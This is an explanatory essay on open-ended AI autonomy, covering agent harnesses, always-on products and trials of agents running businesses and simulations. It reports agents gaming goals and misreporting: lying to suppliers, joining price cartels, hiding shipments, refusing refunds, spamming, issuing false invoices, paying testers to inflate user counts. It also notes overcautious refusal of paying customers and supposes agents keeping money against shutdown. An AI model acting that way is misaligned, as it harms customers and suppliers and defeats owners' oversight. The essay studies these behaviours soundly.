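# Giving a highly capable AI system open-ended autonomy: the case for and against, and the role of sandboxing

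## What does it mean to give an AI system open-ended autonomy?

Open-ended autonomy means giving an AI system a broad goal, no end date and resources of its own, and letting it choose its own tasks. Most people have used AI that answers a question or finishes a job, then does nothing more until the next request. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began selling assistants that keep working between requests and look for things to do, so a limited form of open-ended autonomy is already in ordinary use. People disagree about how much further to go. A system that needs no direction could do a great deal of useful work, but it could also spend money, contact people or alter computers for a long time before anyone checked whether it was doing what they wanted.

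### How a model becomes an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file, send an email or buy anything. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, which engineers often call a harness, connects it to tools so that it can take actions one after another.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, general instructions, a list of the available tools and a short description of the computer the agent is working on, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the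 whole thing back. The model can then make another request, and this can continue for hundreds of steps. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request, and control returns to the user.

In this arrangement, the model can act on the computer only by writing requests, which the harness may or may not carry out. Whoever configures the harness therefore sets the agent's permissions, which are what it may do without asking, such as editing files in one folder or spending up to $50. They can also add approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person or a separate system to agree.

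The basic loop does not restart itself, so a developer who wants an agent to run for weeks has to add something that restarts it and a way to carry information from one run to the next. Carrying information over is awkward because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its "context window") and the harness resends the full history at every step. Codex handles this by compaction: when the history passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Agents can also keep lasting records outside the current prompt. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes long-lived conversations whose history goes into a "memory vault", and cautions that they may cost more to run than short fresh ones. An agent in its third month of work would rely largely on summaries and notes about its first month, and any mistake in them could carry forward.

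### Four things that "autonomy" runs together

People use the word "autonomy" for several properties that need not go together. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue against ranking agents on a single scale. They list seven capacities that make up agency, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. The seventh is autonomy, which they define as the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner can map a room and switch itself on when dust builds up, with nobody supervising, but it only cleans the floor. In another, a driverless taxi has to make split-second decisions in traffic with no time to consult anyone, but the passenger chooses the destination.

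The autonomy of AI agents is much less confusing when four questions are considered separately: how long the system works, what it is allowed to access or change, who chooses its next task, and who can stop it.

How long a system runs probably matters least by itself, although it gets the most attention in headlines. A simple program can check a web page every hour for ten years without making any decisions.

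The system's access includes the files, accounts and money it may use and the people it may contact. An agent that can send messages from an inbox may use the same model and instructions as one that can only read it, but its mistakes reach other people.

*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), an analysis of code that OpenAI has published, distinguishes who holds an agent's alarm, which determines when it next acts, from who holds its task list, which determines what it then does. For an ordinary scheduled job, such as a news summary every morning, a person holds both. Leaked source code from Claude Code, a rival coding agent made by Anthropic, contains a routine that starts itself every 24 hours, once five sessions have accumulated, to tidy up the agent's memories. No human prompts this routine, but its programmers fixed in advance what it does. An agent has much more latitude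 when the model holds both the alarm and the task list.

Chai and Railton observe that people still set the end goals of most current AI systems, and that the freedom of these systems lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. The same is normally true of open-ended autonomy, but a broader goal gives the agent more freedom. A goal like "make this business grow" leaves almost every important decision to the agent.

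The last factor is the power to stop the system. A user may be able to pause an agent at any moment, or the agent may stop when its budget runs out or a monitoring program intervenes. A stop button is only useful if somebody notices that it is needed. It also has to stop everything the agent has started, since an advertising campaign or a program on a rented server can continue after the agent itself has stopped.

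### Questions, bounded tasks and standing goals

These four matters help distinguish three ways of using an AI system. The simplest is to ask it a question. The next is to give it a bounded task, which has a stated result and an end. The third is to give it a standing goal, a broad aim that it pursues until someone stops it.

| | Question on demand | Bounded task | Standing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
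| Example | "Why is my website slow?" | "Get the checkout page to load within a set time" | "Make this online shop grow" |
| How long it works | Usually seconds or minutes | Until it reaches the result, a limit or an obstacle | Until someone stops it or resources run out |
| What it may touch | Often nothing except sources it reads | The files and tools the job needs | Whatever the owner grants; the goal itself sets no limit |
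| Who chooses the next task | The user | The user sets the result and the agent picks the steps | Mostly the agent |
| Who can stop it | It stops by itself | It stops by itself, and the user can stop it early | The owner, or a control the owner has set up |

Bounded tasks can be ordinary. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), which accompanied the July 2025 release of an agent inside ChatGPT, gave the example of planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. The agent might visit several websites and make dozens of small decisions, but the task ends once it has ordered the food.

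Bounded tasks can also be long and difficult. Codex's "Goals" feature, despite its name, is a tool for bounded tasks. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a Goal as a "completion contract" between the user and the agent. For example, a Goal might be to reduce the delay in an online checkout to below 120 milliseconds, measured at the 95th percentile (the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish), while a set of correctness tests continues to pass. The agent makes a change, runs the measurement and tries again. The job is unfinished if the delay has only fallen from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it is below 120 but the tests fail. OpenAI recommends that users state what evidence would prove success, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, and when it should give up and report what blocked it. The agent may mark a Goal as complete when the evidence supports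 it, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it. A spending limit can also end the work.

OpenAI advises against using a Goal when the finish line is vague, as in "Make this better". A standing goal, such as making a shop grow, is vague in the same way. If an agent raises sales by a tenth, they could still rise further. The agent cannot establish from any measurement that it has finished, so someone or something else has to stop it. The instruction also leaves open whether the agent should spend tomorrow writing advertisements, looking for a cheaper supplier or rebuilding the website.

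Autonomy can be more or less open-ended. A system told to watch an internet bill and report any price rise has very little to decide, even though the task has no end date, while one told to sell 500 candles by Christmas has many decisions to make before a clear deadline. Open-ended autonomy combines having no end point with a wide choice of tasks and real resources, and most of the hard questions about it arise from that combination.

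### Standing goals as products

In 2025 the user still set every task, according to Isa Fulford, who worked on the ChatGPT agent at OpenAI. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Fulford said that in future the agent should do things without being asked. OpenAI launched an early attempt at this, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025. It wrote each user a personal briefing every morning. According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, OpenAI retired it in June 2026 after it kept returning to matters that users had settled weeks before and interrupted them at the wrong moments.

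On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a more ambitious product called dots, which are always-on personal agents inside ChatGPT. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The owner can open that computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. When it has no task, a dot searches the owner's connected apps for ways to help, but it can only read during these searches, not send or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication for some work, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

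Before Dots, ChatGPT Work could already spend hours on a complex assignment after a user handed it over (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Dots added continuous background monitoring and could continue the same work across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. In the terms used above, the bigger change was in who chooses the next task.

At first only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have a dot. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use it. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) notes that the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go, still do not include one, and that users can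 pause a dot at any time.

Many of the advertised uses are narrow. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, mentions a "standing assignment" to watch an internet bill and another to check apartment listings against a budget. Others come closer to a real standing goal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a dot could help build a website for a small side business and then keep looking for leads as the business grows. A dot doing this still works under approval rules and monitoring, and the user has to approve every purchase, so it has much less freedom than "autonomous" might suggest. Meta released a similar agent, Muse, in the United States three weeks before dots appeared.

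A second OpenAI project would give the agent more freedom to choose its tasks. In late August 2026, *WIRED* found an unreleased "persistent mode" in the public code of Codex. According to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, the agent would work in this mode until the user put it to sleep, and a related feature named "Proactivity" would have it create follow-up tasks for itself after finishing the original one. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* also lists a tool that lets the agent message the user unprompted, along with an instruction to do so "sparingly".

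According to *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, the agent wakes every one to three minutes during active work, checks whether anything has changed, acts if there is a reason to, and sleeps again. When progress is slow, it waits longer between checks. Because of these pauses, headlines about a machine that never stops were slightly misleading. Before each sleep, the agent writes down its goal, the state of the work, the conditions for finishing and the time of the next check. These notes let it continue the work after earlier text has dropped out of its context window.

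The piece illustrates the mode with an imagined afternoon. The agent repairs a faulty software test, then wakes repeatedly to see whether the repair holds up on the team's shared test system. When one check fails, the agent reads the logs, concludes that a network problem caused the failure, and waits. Once everything passes, it tells the user and mentions two similar risks it has found in the same file. It asks before changing them, because the instructions in the code state that running persistently does not widen what the agent is authorised to do. The mode therefore changes how long the agent works and who picks its tasks, but not its permissions. Where a user has asked for ongoing monitoring, the agent may not decide by itself to stop, so the cost has no built-in limit.

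OpenAI does not appear to have released persistent mode since. In August, a spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing it and had "no immediate plans to launch it". The setting was still disabled on OpenAI's servers in early September, and no report of a launch had surfaced by early December 2026. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* guesses that the reason is poor timing. In ProAgentBench, a test that draws on more than 28,000 real events, the best model judged correctly only 64.4% of the time whether it should step in and help at that moment. Timing may well have been a concern, but OpenAI still launched dots, which also look for work that nobody has assigned, about a month after the discovery.

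### An example: the online shop

None of these products has full open-ended autonomy, so suppose that the owner of a small online shop gives a capable agent one instruction, "make this online shop grow", along with some rented servers, $10,000, an email account and no end date. On the first day, the agent might read the sales records, decide that the shop needs more visitors, spend $200 on advertisements and leave itself a note to check the results. By the second month, it might be negotiating with suppliers, answering customers, changing prices and renting more servers without any new instruction from the owner. Some of this would be what the owner hoped for, but the owner never said whether the agent may write flattering reviews of the shop's products, email people who did not ask to hear from it, or keep money in reserve in case somebody tries to shut the project down. The owner can still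 end the experiment by closing the accounts and switching off the servers, provided that the owner controls all of them and has some reason to check on the agent.

People who want the benefits of such an agent without the worst risks most often propose two safeguards, sandboxing and staged autonomy. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what a program can read, change, spend or contact. The agent might run a copy of the shop there, with simulated customers and pretend money. Staged autonomy means widening an agent's permissions step by step, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. The agent might start with a $50 limit and get access to the full $10,000 only after months of good results.

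## What have models done when given a broad goal and left to run?

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, the first popular program for having a model pursue a broad goal on its own. A user typed in a goal, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into tasks, attempt them and write new ones. It often got stuck repeating the same steps. A few weeks later, an anonymous user gave a modified copy, ChaosGPT, a list of goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further.

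More informative trials began in 2025, when models could keep track of a job for longer. Most put an agent in charge of a small business, because the owner can state the goal in one sentence and measure the result by the bank balance.

### Project Vend: Claude runs a shop

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. According to the instructions, which Willison reproduces in part in *Project Vend*, the agent owned a vending machine, its task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai, a journalist at the news site Futurism.

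Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes, which were necessary because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

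Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused requests for dangerous information. But it was bad at making money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius bought a large batch and priced them below cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

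On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and resumed its normal work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended.

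The shop lost money. Anthropic blamed poor tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant, which probably made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

For the second phase, the two companies changed most of the setup at once. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), they moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it new instructions, a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius still had to ask a human before buying anything. It opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

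One of Anthropic's most useful changes was a checklist that required the agent to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. Anthropic also installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some mornings, staff found that the two agents had spent the night sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same blind spots as the agent it supervised.

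People could still fool the new Claudius. It and Cash were ready to sign a contract that fixed the January price of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir was now the company's chief executive, after a vote it had seen no evidence of.

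Profits may have improved partly because Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who had not grown tired of it, try both versions of the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent there went broke after starting with $1,000 and buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

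Andon Labs has run similar businesses elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. In 2026 the company leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to run it. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), business was strong in the first two weeks.

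### Vending-Bench: a simulated year in business

Real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, now in its second version, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The machine's spot costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may ask for refunds. A full run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

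Vending-Bench mainly tests whether an agent can stay organised for a long time. Its goal is broad but has an end date, so it is not quite a test of a standing goal. Models have improved quickly, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month.

These results are from September 2026 and are averaged over five or six runs. The notes on conduct also draw on Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct occurred in the Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

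| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

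Andon Labs once calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned. The profits are simulated, but each run costs real money, about $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. Several models lied by this standard. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another, it cut the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the result as a former distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. An agent rereads its notes for the rest of the run, so one recorded decision to cheat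 can lead it to keep cheating.

Claude Opus 5 gave some of the clearest evidence that an agent can recognise a legal limit and still work around it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model noticed that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and later proposed that the competitors divide up products or agree on minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with rivals. Over six Arena runs it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 reasoned at one point that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

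Misconduct has not fallen steadily as models have improved. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reported that their successor behaved better but earned less. Less than two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) called the next model a step back and argued that it had found ways to justify bad conduct to itself. No GPT model was found lying to suppliers until GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra leads the table without lying, which shows that an agent can do well without cheating, but a higher score doesn't guarantee honesty.

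A newer problem is that models recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as a simulation and recalled details from the paper that describes it. The agent treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, since Andon Labs builds dishonest suppliers and refund demands into the simulation. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th.

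### Real businesses with real money

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, an AI research company, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a real business for 24 hours and told it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an unusually permissive set-up. The agent, named Saul by the company, had administrator access to its own Mac mini, an email account, $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card and no limit on how much text it could process.

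Saul began sensibly. It checked the cash, revenue, subscriptions and user numbers, made several legitimate improvements to the app's code, and concluded that finding customers mattered more than further engineering. But bot detectors and the limits of its browser tools kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors blocked its attempts to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. Google Chrome also used up the computer's memory and froze it for three hours, and Saul's records contain no sign that it noticed the cause.

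As the deadline approached, its methods got worse. It sent many unsolicited emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also set up a $99.50 campaign for 50 testers on TestFi, a service that pays people to try software, and included an incentive for them to buy a subscription. In effect, it was paying people to become customers to make the figures look better.

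Saul had trouble even paying for this. It couldn't get the security code for one virtual card. When its login for another card expired, Saul signed in again with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer through a payment company, and when that failed too, it emailed TestFi for instructions. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

Some contact with outsiders went well. Saul asked Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, for permission to mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts said yes, and when a bot check blocked the agent from posting, he agreed to post the message himself.

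The report's headline gives a loss of $447, but the balances in it fall only from $350.00 to $250.50. The $99.50 difference is exactly the price of the TestFi campaign. The other $347.50 was probably the cost of running the model, rather than money the agent spent on the business. Bottleneck Labs counted such costs as losses when it repeated the experiment. Saul had processed 320.7 million tokens (pieces of text) of input, so $347.50 would be about $1.08 per million.

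Bottleneck Labs repeated the experiment in September 2026, giving seven models $300 each and telling them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Its report, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), records $0 in revenue, 2,797 spam emails and $12,431 in false invoices. Qwen 3.8 sent the invoices. After its providers blocked it for sending too many emails, it used the payment service Stripe to bill strangers for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Other agents barely tried. Almost all of them slept for most of the three days, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break. The agents spent about $360 on real transactions, and running the models cost about $2,800.

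The agents in Andon Labs' latest trial behaved better but also lost money. On 30 November 2026, the company gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and left them to come up with their own ideas. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and could start more agents. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, and each business had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

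All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that the funeral business lost $503, more than any other, despite its sales. Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per business. Andon Labs attributed Astra's caution more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule so strictly.

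Neon needed the least help and came last. It twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have, while Fable refused to enter a false birth date. Neon's offences were much less serious than fake invoices. Better models may be part of the reason, but the rule against contacting strangers also blocked the route that Saul and Grok had used, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the models.

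### The AI Village

In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, agents from several companies pursue a goal for days or weeks. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat where anyone can watch them work. Their first goal, in spring 2025, was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in a month.

A more recent goal involved trading on prediction markets, where people bet on whether events will happen. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an agent that reasoned carefully about individual trades but made some ordinary mistakes. It misread the rules of a market on whether Nintendo would sue someone, and it lost on another trade because it compared the wrong deadline, then posted a correction. It also invented so many procedures for itself that somebody had to prompt it to start acting.

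After election night in November 2026, the agent rechecked all 558 of its bets. It found 20 losing bets missing from its payout record, worth 186 units of the market's currency, and publicly lowered its reported profit. The same model had bought fake customers for GutCheck four months earlier. The two trials differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but in the Village the agent had weeks to work, an audience, and a direct way to pursue its goal. In the GutCheck trial, Saul had a deadline that night and had failed at nearly everything else it tried.

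### Agents with no task at all

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put 13 copies of Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each and gave them no goal. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which they called Eko, could walk, jump, and carry, place and throw objects. A program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the island was reset and the model's context was wiped, so Eko's only record of earlier hours was a folder of notes.

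Eko had no task, but it was given a personality in a file: it was "naturally curious", became bored easily and loved exploring. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with no direction.

The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes into towers and tested how far objects would fly. One spelled its name in cubes, set up a bowling alley and later laid out constellations on the ground. Another drew a different picture in each of 25 consecutive sessions. One agent celebrated a 50-throw juggling record, then worked out that the throws had been too quick to be real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Some agents occasionally rested, answering each prompt to continue with a single full stop.

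The agents also learned from their time on the island. Cloos and colleagues later gave the 13 agents four set tasks and compared them with 13 new copies that had never seen the island. When the task was to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight of the experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects to the top of the highest hill, and the newcomers got 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

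The model had not changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by editing the notes. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and when they deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Six agents had also discovered that an object thrown mid-jump goes much higher, which the simulator's builders had not known. Without its notes on this technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest hill.

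Notes could also do harm. One agent wrote a note that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. The note was wrong, and the agent's towers got taller once the researchers deleted it. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and did not get onto one in 30 hours.

Researchers disagree about whether Eko was really playing. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt agreed that the behaviour meets some of his criteria for play. Other researchers wanted more evidence about cognition and motivation. Phillip Isola, a co-author of the paper, stressed that the agent had learned from human culture and that engineers had trained it before it reached the island.

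None of the agents pursued a single objective to the exclusion of everything else, which matters more for open-ended autonomy and is mildly reassuring. But the island had no money, no other people and no way to gain more computing power, so an agent inclined to accumulate such things would have had no opportunity.

Other researchers have put many agents in one simulated world. *Generative Agents* (2023), from Stanford and Google, filled a small virtual town with 25 characters, who made daily plans and spread word of a Valentine's Day party. *Project Sid* (2024) put larger groups in the game Minecraft. Cloos and colleagues point out that much of what these agents appeared to want came from the designers, who supplied identities and memories in the first study and traits and community objectives in the second. These simulations show that agents can keep up a social routine, but they are weak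 evidence about the goals agents would choose for themselves.

### Incompetence, excess and timidity

Many of the failures were due to incompetence. Claudius made up a payment account and sold metal cubes below cost, Saul failed to detect that its computer had run out of memory, and Eko got facts about blocks wrong. Such mistakes have become less common. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shop usually covered its costs, and the best Vending-Bench agents now run a simulated company for a year without breaking down. Newer models explain only part of the shop's improvement, because better tools and a checklist were introduced at the same time.

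Claudius kept giving discounts for a different reason. It could explain why it should stop, but it tended to put friendly customers ahead of its instruction to make a profit. More training in running businesses might fix this, but it might also produce agents that pursue profit too hard.

The lies to suppliers, price cartels, refused refunds, fake invoices and paid testers all came from pursuing the goal too hard. In each case, the agent tried to improve the number its owner had asked for by doing something the owner would probably have forbidden. In Saul's case, fifty paid testers would have raised the user count without making GutCheck a better business, so the agent was pursuing a stand-in for the goal. This kind of failure has appeared and disappeared from one model to the next, with no clear downward trend.

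Incompetence can also lead to misconduct. Saul tried honest advertising first and turned to spam and buying users when that failed, and Qwen sent invoices after its emails stopped getting through. A more capable agent might have found real customers and had no reason to cheat. But that is hard to rely on, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol cheated in Vending-Bench even though their businesses were profitable.

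The most recent models have also failed by doing too little. Claude Fable 5.2 treated a simulated year as an exam and ordered too cautiously, and GPT-6.2 Astra won a business competition by doing very little business. Such caution is better than losing $200, but it would not give an owner a growing shop. It also makes the trials harder to interpret, because an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to behave badly.

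Most people would struggle to build a profitable company from nothing in three days, so the poor financial results deserve some allowance. Nobody gave a human entrepreneur the same $1,000 and 77 hours, so the closest human comparison is the share of advertising clicks that led to a purchase, which Faisal gives as 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for a typical business run by people.

### What the trials left out

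The agents in these trials started with small sums, none more than about $1,000. The entire Eko study, including runs with several other models, cost about $8,000 in fees. AI companies have spent far more on long scientific and mathematical runs, but those agents had a stated problem to solve. None of the trials gave a leading model a standing goal together with a large computing budget, thousands of copies of itself or the ability to train a successor.

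Most of the trials were also short or had a deadline the agent knew about. Project Vend, which came closest to a real standing goal, ran for months, but humans approved its purchases, stocked its shelves and stepped in when things went wrong. The trials with the most freedom lasted between one and three days. We therefore still don't know how a capable agent would behave in its sixth month with nobody watching closely, when it might have savings, business partners and several hundred pages of its own notes.

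The trials also weren't designed to measure how an agent with a growing business would respond to being switched off. Saul had administrator access to its computer and no reason to expect anyone to interfere before the 24 hours were up. But the owner of the online shop might want to close it in a good year, when the agent is halfway through a plan to expand.

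## What is gained, and could bounded tasks give the same?

The economic argument for open-ended autonomy is that people's time is scarcer than computing power. A person has to think of each bounded task, describe it and review the result. If twenty agents each need a new assignment every hour, their manager gets a request every three minutes. Longer assignments reduce this load, and a standing goal reduces it the most because it has no end point.

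Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part took. Suppose an agent's work accounts for nine-tenths of the time a project takes, and a person's work accounts for the rest. If the agent becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of its original time. That is only about nine times faster, because the person's part takes as long as before. Removing the person would remove this limit, but also whatever the person contributed, such as noticing that the agent was solving the wrong problem.

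### Work that nobody can assign

Some aims are hard to split into tasks beforehand. What a shop should do in its sixth week depends on what happened in the first five, and the owner may not know enough to ask for the right thing. An early tester of OpenAI's dots had forgotten to bill a publication, so he could not have told an agent to send the invoice.

Discovery may have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue that a system more capable than any human would have to make discoveries without end. They doubt that training on ever larger collections of existing text will produce such a system, which would have to form and test its own explanations and choose what to learn from.

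They define a system as open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. An observer who has seen everything the system produced up to time t tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T, with expected error E[ℓ(t, T)]. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later. The output is learnable if E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T, so seeing more of the output always improves the prediction.

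A television showing random static is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about static. One that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns is not open-ended either, because the old patterns don't help the observer predict the next. A stream of new aircraft designs might surprise both a mouse and an engineering student, but only the student could learn from it.

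AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended by this definition. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and the experts played better after studying them. But AlphaGo only played Go. It had no money or email account, and it could not choose its own goal. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense without having open-ended autonomy. It might work inside a simulation, or people might choose each new problem after seeing the last result.

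However, an agent in a closed world can run out of new things to learn. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. After about a month of training, it began gaining fewer new abilities, partly because the tasks were not varied enough. This is a reason to give a system meant to make discoveries contact with the real world, although laboratory data or a supervised experiment might be enough.

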